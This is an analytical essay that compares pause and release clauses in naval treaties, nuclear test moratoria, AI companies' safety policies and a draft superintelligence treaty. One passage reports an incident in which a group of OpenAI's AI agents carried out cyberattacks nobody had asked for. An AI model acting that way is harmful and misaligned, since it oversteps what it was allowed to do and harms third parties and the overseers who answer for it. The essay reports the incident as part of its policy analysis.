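The new ceiling seems to have restrained American designers for a while. The United States ordered its next battleships, the Iowa class, at 45,000 tons. War in Europe ended the treaty in practice in September 1939, and the United States then designed a class of about 60,500 tons, which it never built. The war also changed what the navy wanted, so the treaty can't explain the whole difference.

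The clauses worked less well as a response to what Japan was building. Its new battleships displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. The parties had raised their tonnage limit to match rumours about the ships, but the rumoured tonnage was too low by a quarter or more. They also kept the 16-inch gun limit without knowing that Japan had exceeded it.

Raising a limit to answer one outsider can also help another rival. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, so a change meant to answer Japan also allowed Germany to build battleships of up to 45,000 tons. Germany was already building two battleships well above the old limit while declaring them at 35,000 tons. The new limit permitted ships of that size, so Germany benefited whether or not Britain had discovered the breach.

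The escalator clauses did not stop the naval race, and under the 1936 treaty they were unlikely to. The treaty did not cap the number of ships, so a party could expand its navy as much as it liked without invoking an escalator clause. In May 1938, six weeks before the protocol, the United States passed a law to enlarge its navy by 20%.

### An outsider clause for training compute

An AI agreement could combine the proportional rule of 1930 with the consultation period of 1936. Suppose the United States and China limit any training run to 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors establish that a company in a third country has started a run of 3 × 10²⁶. The clause might work as follows:

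- Either party may notify the other and present the evidence.
- They have 30 days to check it and to press the third country to stop the run.
- If the run continues, the limit rises to 3 × 10²⁶ for both parties, and no higher.
- Inspections and all other limits stay in force.

If the agreement had set different limits for the two countries, the clause could raise both by the same percentage, as Article 21 did. Releasing both countries from the limit would be simpler but would give up far more of the pause. Finke's proposal relies on withdrawal instead.

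The hardest part of the clause to write is the standard of proof. Inspectors have no right to enter a country that has not joined, so the parties might have only an estimate of its largest run, perhaps between 2 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Raising the limit to the lower figure may leave the outsider ahead, as Japan was, while raising it to the higher one may allow runs much larger than the outsider's. The clause could set the limit at the lower figure, or at the higher one if the outsider refuses an inspection. This would turn Hull's improvised argument of 1938 into a rule. It would also give the outsider a reason to cooperate, if it wanted the parties' limit to stay low. An outsider with other reasons for secrecy might refuse anyway, and the limit would then rise without good evidence.

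Parties that matched the outsider's compute exactly might still fall short of its capabilities, since the outsider might have better algorithms. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of a battleship's strength, but a government could at least compare the ship's guns and armour with a rival ship's.

The naval treaties suggest a further safeguard. The Washington treaty barred its parties from building oversized warships for other countries or transferring their own warships to foreign navies. Without a similar ban in an AI pause agreement, a party that wanted a higher compute limit could sell chips or rent computing power to an outsider, wait for the outsider to exceed the limit, and then invoke the clause.

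Timing would matter more than it did for battleships. Article 25 applied as soon as an outsider authorised an oversized ship, years before the ship could fight. A compute clause that applied only after proof of a finished training run would leave the parties facing a rival model already in use. The clause could instead apply when an outsider starts a run above the limit or assembles enough chips for one. An earlier trigger gives the parties more time but makes mistakes more likely, because a country may buy the chips for other work. The parties could lower the limit again after such a mistake, but by then they might already have trained larger models.

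## Nuclear test moratoria: pauses that end when a rival tests

Pauses in nuclear testing have usually allowed a party to resume testing without limit after a single test by a rival, whereas the escalator clauses of 1936 loosened one limit at a time. The United States has paused on such terms twice, informally from 1958 to 1961 and under a law passed in 1992. A treaty opened for signature in 1996 would ban tests permanently and worldwide, but it has never taken effect.

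### 1958: a one-year offer

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested hydrogen bombs, and people worldwide were worried about radioactive fallout. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of test-ban talks, planned for 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under the agreement he hoped to negotiate, the pause would continue a year at a time if inspections worked and the parties made progress on wider arms control (Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958)).

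The known start date gave both sides a reason to hurry. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last fifty days before the pause, about half of them safety tests, according to the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*. The Soviet Union missed the deadline and tested on 1 and 3 November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would hold back "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too, and the pause survived because Eisenhower had chosen not to resume testing.

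The United States and Britain later extended their one-year pause by two months, to the end of 1959. The Soviet Union responded that it would not test until another country did, Time reported. On 29 December, Eisenhower let the American commitment expire. He said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption in advance. He did not specify how much notice it would give. Five days later, Nikita Khrushchev repeated that the Soviet Union would not test unless Western nations did (Nuclear Weapon Archive). The pause lasted another twenty months on the basis of these two statements.

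France had never joined the moratorium, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing eighteen months later, it complained about the French tests, but after such a long delay they were probably more of an excuse than a cause.

#### What counted as a test

Nobody had defined a nuclear test. In 1959 American designers realised that four types of weapon already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives. To find out, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory secretly conducted 35 experiments with bomb explosives and a much reduced amount of uranium or plutonium. Eisenhower approved the series as "not a nuclear weapon test" before the first experiment in January 1960. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that the largest released as much nuclear energy as 0.4 pounds of high explosive.

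The safety problem was real and the energy released was tiny, so the ruling was reasonable. But the United States had set the limit alone and in secret. Soviet officials who learned of the experiments could have called them a breach.

### 1961: secret preparations and a surprise

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It then conducted about fifty atmospheric tests in sixty days, with more explosive power than all previous tests by all countries combined.

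A week after the Soviet Union resumed testing, American intelligence analysts estimated that Moscow had probably decided to resume in late July and that work at its test sites had been under way for many months (*Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961)). President John F. Kennedy later told the public that the Soviets had prepared in secret while pretending to negotiate (White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962)).

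The analysts' account was less damning than Kennedy's. They described the site work as "contingency" preparation and thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing first. Soviet leaders had some reason to expect this, because the United States was digging new tunnels in Nevada so that it could test within ninety days of an order. In June 1961 Kennedy had allowed preliminary planning for new tests, and US intelligence agencies had studied how the world would react to them (*Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (1961)). The analysts also saw other Soviet motives, including research on missile defence and a wish to look strong in the dispute over Berlin. The evidence doesn't show whether the Soviet Union meant to break the pause from the start of its preparations or only wanted to be able to.

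#### How long the United States needed

The American restart time depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | Decision | First test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground, in Nevada | 5 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 | 10 days |
| In the atmosphere, over the Pacific | 10 October 1961 | Late April 1962 | Over six months |
| Underground, today | Any future order | None since 1992 | 24 to 36 months (official estimate) |

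The first underground test was small, at 2.6 kilotons, and it leaked radioactive gas. Kennedy wanted atmospheric tests because the United States could not test its larger weapons underground. He approved them in principle in October and gave the final order in March, according to Air Force Magazine (2012). The ninety-day readiness programme had worked, but only for underground tests, which were less important. Nearly eight months passed between the first Soviet explosion and the first American atmospheric test in response.

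The delay seems to have done little lasting harm. Kennedy said that the Soviet tests alone had not given Moscow nuclear superiority, though he feared that another unanswered series might. New warheads, unlike new AI models, take years to build and deploy.

### Readiness as insurance and temptation

Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected another pause with laboratories on permanent standby. He argued that leading scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and said his government had found the plan "impossible of execution".

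Los Alamos had already had this problem when much of its testing staff moved to other work less than a year into the pause. Thorn and Westervelt credit the secret safety experiments with restoring some of the lost skill, which helped when full testing resumed. Readiness therefore depended partly on experiments that were close to the testing the pause was meant to stop.

Readiness also created pressure to test. Between the start of the pause and 1962, American laboratories developed some 30 weapons that their scientists were anxious to test fully (Time's *The Atom*). Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the period, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. A state that can restart in ten days loses little if its rival cheats, but its tunnels, staff and untried designs would also be useful if it cheated first, and its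 rival can see at least the tunnels.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. American military chiefs would support such treaties only if the country kept the ability to resume banned tests. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) traces this demand to the Soviet Union's surprise resumption of testing in 1961. Underground testing continued, with 713 more tests in Nevada by 1992.

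AI developers could stay ready to resume more easily than Kennedy's laboratories could, because the chips and engineers needed for a run above a compute limit could spend the pause on smaller, permitted runs. But this would also make preparation for a breach hard to distinguish from ordinary business. A pause agreement could state which preparations are allowed and let inspectors check them, whereas in 1961 neither side had any right to ask what the other's tunnels were for.

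### The 1992 law

The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, and France halted its tests in April 1992. That autumn Congress attached the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, named after three senators, to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. The amendment had three stages:

1. The United States would not test for nine months, until July 1993.
2. It could then carry out up to 15 tests, mostly to improve weapon safety, until the end of September 1996.
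3. After 30 September 1996 it could not test underground "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", which would end the prohibition.

President Bill Clinton decided in July 1993 not to use the 15 tests. China tested that October, and Clinton responded with a directive to keep the United States able to resume testing within two to three years. The United States did not resume testing, even though China continued until July 1996 and France carried out six more tests in 1995 and early 1996.

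The third stage is still in American law, with the same wording and date (U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*). It names no country, so a test by a distant or friendly state counts as much as one by Russia. Nobody has to find that the foreign test harmed the United States. The law gives no procedure for deciding whether a test has taken place, and nothing in it restores the prohibition once a test has ended it.

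India tested on 11 May 1998, nineteen months after the cut-off date, and Pakistan followed on 28 May (Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*). On a plain reading, India's first test ended the American prohibition permanently, although neither country was a nuclear rival of the United States. Since then the American pause has rested on presidential policy. Even defence specialists can miss this. The Washington Times (December 2025) reported that a pending defence bill would end the moratorium, but the passage it quoted was the 1992 trigger.

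In 2026 Steven Horsford, who represents Nevada in Congress, proposed a replacement law. It would allow an American test only if another country tested after the law took effect or if there were a technical need, and the president would have to notify Congress at least 180 days beforehand (Horsford, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The 1998 tests could then no longer justify an American test, and the notice period would leave time to examine the evidence for any new foreign one.

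An AI pause with the 1992 wording would end permanently the first time any foreign laboratory exceeded the cap, however far behind that laboratory was. Some AI companies' pledges have similar triggers. Negotiators could avoid this problem by naming the states or capabilities that matter and specifying who judges the evidence. But the American record suggests that an easily met trigger does less damage than one might expect. Foreign tests gave the United States grounds to resume testing in 1958, 1993 and 1998, but it resumed only in 1961, when its main rival began a huge series of tests. In the other cases, it evidently thought it had more to lose from a new round of testing than from a few foreign explosions.

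### A treaty that 44 states must ratify

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but takes effect only once 44 listed states have ratified it. These states helped negotiate the treaty and had nuclear reactors at the time. China, Russia and Britain had insisted on a rule that would include India, Israel and Pakistan, because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test. India announced before the vote that it would not sign, so the negotiators knew the treaty might never enter into force.

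The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the position of the 44 states in December 2025.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Ratified | 35 states, including Britain and France |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that 179 states had ratified it. Further ratifications by unlisted states would not bring it into force, because any of the nine listed states that have not ratified can block it by doing nothing.

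Yet testing almost stopped. States had carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests in the half-century before the treaty. Since it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and these are the three listed states that never signed. Signing may have helped, because under the Vienna Convention a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. But the five older nuclear powers had also learned much of what they needed from earlier tests, and could increasingly rely on computer simulation. A ban can also appeal to the country that is ahead. In 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers concluded that one would "freeze the edge" the United States held.

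The 44-state rule protected each government from being bound while an important rival stayed free, but it also gave the most reluctant state a veto. An AI pause could instead take effect among the first few members and rely on an outsider clause, as the naval powers did in 1936 when Japan stayed out.

#### Disputes over very small tests

The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's tests. But members can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, and the sensors can miss very small explosions.

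Governments disagree about what the test ban covers. The United States, Britain and France apply a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Since 2019 the State Department has said that Russia has carried out experiments above zero yield, and it has raised concerns about China. Russia and China may regard such experiments as permitted, according to a National Academies of Sciences report that the Congressional Research Service cites. These experiments would resemble the ones Eisenhower approved in 1960. Thorn and Westervelt recall that American officials preparing for test-ban talks in the late 1970s settled on a limit equal to 100 pounds of explosive. Later governments moved to zero.

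An automatic trigger is hard to apply while governments disagree about what counts as a nuclear test or whether one has happened. If the term covers a nuclear energy release equal to a thousandth of a pound of TNT, an American president could claim that Russia met the condition years ago, on evidence that other governments can't check. If it covers only explosions that the sensors can detect, a rival can experiment below that level without freeing the other parties from the moratorium. A limit on training compute is at least numerical, but the parties would still have to agree on how to measure a training run and whose measurement counts.

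### Russia's revocation and Trump's order

In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. President Vladimir Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. Since the treaty wasn't in force, the revocation did not free Russia from any working inspection or limit, but it weakened the claim that the nuclear powers were moving toward a permanent ban.

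On 30 October 2025, the day of the trade truce in Busan, Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary left unclear whether the order meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). "On an equal basis" therefore has the same weakness as the 1992 trigger, because the parties disagree about what the others are doing.

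Some former Trump officials have argued for a return to testing, to keep American weapons technically superior or to gain leverage in talks with Russia and China. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, similarly argued that the United States would probably learn less from a new round than its rivals would, because it has conducted 1,054 tests, far more than China, and has better computer models. The case against testing seems stronger as long as existing weapons work, and the head of the American weapons programme said in 2024 that there was no technical reason to test.

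By September 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had still not taken effect, thirty years after it opened for signature. The voluntary pause still held, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was warning that one new test could lead to others. Putin had promised in October 2025 to "respond in kind" to any tests. The United States would need two to three years to prepare an underground test, mainly because of safety and environmental rules that a president could waive in an emergency. Steeves thinks it may take even longer because of decades of staff losses and ageing sites. This delay would keep the United States from responding quickly to a surprise Russian test, but it also works like a long notice period, since other governments would probably see the work in Nevada and have time to object before the test.

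## AI companies' pledges and what releases them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety policy for their most capable models. Each policy lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. A company pauses under its policy only if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. All three policies also make allowance for careless rivals, as the American law of 1992 did for foreign nuclear tests. Under these policies, however, the company that wants to be released decides whether a rival's conduct releases it.

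### What a careless rival changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest clause releasing a company from its pledge. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

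OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The release clause's conditions do not apply to this ordinary assessment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might show how much weight it gave to a rival, but it does not have to announce that it has lowered a requirement.

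Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only the less visible kind of allowance. Google considers other public models whenever it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If they are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. The April 2026 revision, described in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), added a lower tier of dangerous capabilities, for which Google makes the same comparison. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the deployment test does not consider rivals' safeguards. But for those models too, Google can accept protection against theft that only matches what other companies give similar models.

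In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay only while certain things are true of its competitors, whereas OpenAI starts with a requirement and lists what loosens it. Anthropic's promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

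- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is not ahead and even one of those competitors is careless. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" pausing but has not promised to. Some of its safeguards don't depend on competitors, including its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

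| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Similar public models have weaker safeguards | Anthropic has no clear lead, and it lacks strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe |
| Judge | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body | Anthropic, using its "best judgment" |
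| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement | No specific duty to announce it | No specific duty to announce it, though Anthropic publishes regular risk reports |
| Size of the loosening | Down to just above the rival's level, in one area | No fixed floor on misuse safeguards | The duty to delay ends, but basic safeguards stay |
| Way back | None stated | Google may reassess a model after release | The duty returns if the conditions are met again |

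OpenAI's clause has a partial snapback. Because its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, OpenAI has to tighten them again if the rival strengthens its own. But nothing requires OpenAI to restore its earlier safeguards if the rival withdraws its model.

The clause also limits the loosening to one area, as the naval treaty of 1930 did, but how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards there depends entirely on the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's would stop 40%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 41%, provided it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

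### One careless company and everyone else

That last condition is weaker when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless company releases a model that creates a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Five others each calculate that relaxing their own safeguards would add one percentage point, and each considers that too small to matter. If all five relax their safeguards, the chance rises to 15%, though no company has broken its policy.

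A single competitor can also affect Anthropic's second promise, but in a different way, because the promise requires strong evidence about all competitors. If each of five competitors independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, there would be a 59% chance that all five met it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, so a competitor with good safeguards could prevent the promise from taking effect by keeping them secret.

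OpenAI's release clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the policy guarantees no safety practices at all. That is a fair reading of what OpenAI has bound itself to do, since its leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations and the company can rewrite the policy. But this does not mean OpenAI will neglect safety, and in 2026 it held back training without citing any rival.

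### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In its first policy, in 2023, and in that policy's successors, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only with the required safeguards. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if a rival passed the threshold without equivalent measures, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

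In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic gives the familiar reason that a developer which paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace, and adds that such a developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so no rival's conduct had released it from the old promise. Anthropic replaced the promise in advance because it expected the promise to become too burdensome to keep. A release clause could not have constrained that decision, because a company that can rewrite its policy does not need to meet the policy's conditions.

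*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was on balance better than commitments a company would not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A rival that had counted on the old promise now knows not to rely on it, but also has less reason to hold back.

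#### Changing a policy without notice

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new version with a list of the changes, but it may do so on the day they take effect. The notice period can therefore be zero, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

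Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and some strengthened outside review. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The July version, however, narrowed what counts as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, so that the overall pace stayed constant, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. It argues that such a trend is likely to continue rather than accelerate. This reading of the danger is reasonable, but it changes when the promises to delay apply, and Anthropic made the change alone.

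### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, now known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls.

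OpenAI decided on 7 August that another model, Astra, might have reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It had also put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not make either step conditional on what rivals did, although it said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

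This was a partial halt. Some Astra training continued under stricter security, while many other tasks stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems. The framework requires a halt at the Critical level only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and decides when it is complete, so it controls when its own pause ends.

In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, but still referred readers to the 2025 framework. The update had been an expectation rather than a pledge, and OpenAI had announced in August that a revision was coming. But the rules for the most dangerous models were unfinished when the first such model arrived, so OpenAI had to settle them under commercial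 pressure.

The episode weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone, but a two-week pause doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back for six months while its rivals overtook it.

### The slowdown commitments from September

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites the OpenAI incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. The plan starts with action by single companies, moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

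Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That promise depends on Anthropic changing its mind about its own product, regardless of what rivals do.

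OpenAI's leaders made two proposals of their own in November. The table sets them beside Anthropic's commitments.

| Commitment or proposal | End date | Depends on rivals? | How it loosens or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | None, as access is "ongoing" | No | No agreed procedure |
| Anthropic: wait before using a new model for capability research | 14 days for each model | No | The wait runs out |
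| Anthropic: training delay | At least six weeks | No | Anthropic resumes after the minimum |
| Pachocki: common limits | None | Yes, developers would commit jointly | Research reaches a stated milestone |
| Altman and Brockman: limits on superintelligence | None | Yes, companies would agree on them | Developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards |

#### Anthropic's own steps

The embedded evaluators are outside experts with "employee-like access" who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step", and by November it had begun working with evaluators. They could notice a broken promise much sooner than the public. But they have access only because Anthropic grants it, and Iran and Russia have both kept inspectors out while remaining in treaties that required inspections.

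Anthropic's other two steps are small enough to need no release clause. If it produced a new model every sixteen weeks, a 14-day wait would withhold the new model from capability research for an eighth of each cycle. A six-week delay is about a fifth of the seven-month lead that Finke thinks American companies have over Chinese ones, though Anthropic's lead over its American rivals is probably much shorter. A company can accept delays this short without knowing what its rivals will do, but it could hardly accept a year's delay on the same terms.

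Amodei calls these "voluntary and unilateral actions" and hopes to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic does, a rival can't treat them as terms of a bargain, because the rival doesn't know what would make Anthropic stop taking them and Anthropic has asked for nothing in return.

#### OpenAI's proposed limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress across companies by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). He published some of OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

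Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once they reached it, the developers would move to a higher limit and a new milestone. This gives them a reason to do safety research, because it is the only permitted way to raise the limit. But Pachocki does not specify who would certify the milestone, and a company eager to resume training would want a lenient judge.

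The limit could also accidentally favour one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, or word fragments, than OpenAI's do, which makes Anthropic's perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two companies' models predict text equally well, with a total prediction error of 0.96 per word on a logarithmic scale. If the first model uses 1.2 tokens per word and the second uses 1.5, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Under a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue. Measuring error per character of the same text would remove this distortion. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements alongside perplexity, so the objection is a reason to define the limit carefully rather than to reject it.

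Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed broader limits on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while companies continue to build smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the leading companies to agree on the limits. The proposal's two principles are "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a rule that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

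Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too strong if an independent body has to accept the demonstration, because a developer that failed would have to stop. If each company accepts its own demonstration, Downes is mostly right. The principles also leave open what the other companies may do if one passes a threshold early. Those companies might still have to hold back, or all be released at once, and a company would want to know which before agreeing.

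#### The White House accord

According to Amodei, September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Unlike the companies' separate policies, it brings several rivals into one arrangement. But a signatory can stop following it without invoking a withdrawal clause or proving that a rival has cheated, and no binding notice period gives the others time to respond. The main consequences of leaving would be embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House.

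### The companies' case for law

The companies reply to these criticisms that restraint by one of them achieves little if the others continue. Google writes that its safeguards would effectively reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems, and whether that case is good enough. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

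A law would address the pledges' two main weaknesses, because an outside body would decide whether a company could proceed, and the company could not cancel its obligations by publishing a new policy. A law could also permit coordination that companies may not be able to arrange themselves. In September Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. That may help explain why the companies have made separate promises instead of signing a contract with proper exit terms. An American law would still not bind Chinese developers, so it would need its own outsider clause.

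The argument is persuasive when applied to a long pause, which a single company probably could not sustain. It is less persuasive as a defence of the release clauses, because every company can argue that its absence from the frontier would leave the field to someone worse, and if all of them act on that argument, none slows down. A company can also let someone else judge whether a rival's conduct has released it from its pledge, without waiting for a law. OpenAI could promise to lower its safeguards only after independent evaluators had confirmed that a rival's were weaker, and to restore them within a fixed time once the rival improved. The evaluators would need access to the rival as well as to OpenAI, so all the companies have a practical reason to let them in.

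## A draft superintelligence treaty that makes leavers give up their hardware

A treaty could bind Chinese developers, which an American law cannot do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted one. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades. A state could leave, but it would first have to surrender or disable the chips it would need to resume development.

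### What members accept

The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Some models already in use exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Members could keep running existing models. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods.

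Under the draft treaty, any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would count as a "covered chip cluster" and have to stay in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their peak speed, would need about four years for a run of 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could do little with a cluster small enough to be exempt.

A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring under an Executive Council. The council's first two members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

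### Article XV, step by step

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, so it has no sunset clause. A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition also found in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It does not have to say what the events are. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, requires such a statement and 90 days' notice, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The omission looks like a mistake, because the other members could learn from a statement of reasons what might persuade the state to stay.

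The notice period is twelve months, four times as long as the NPT's. During that year the departing state must do three things:

1. It cooperates with the technical body and council members, who are to certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves.
2. It moves every covered chip cluster out of its territory to control that the Executive Council approves, or makes the chips permanently inoperable.
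3. It does the same with its equipment for making advanced chips.

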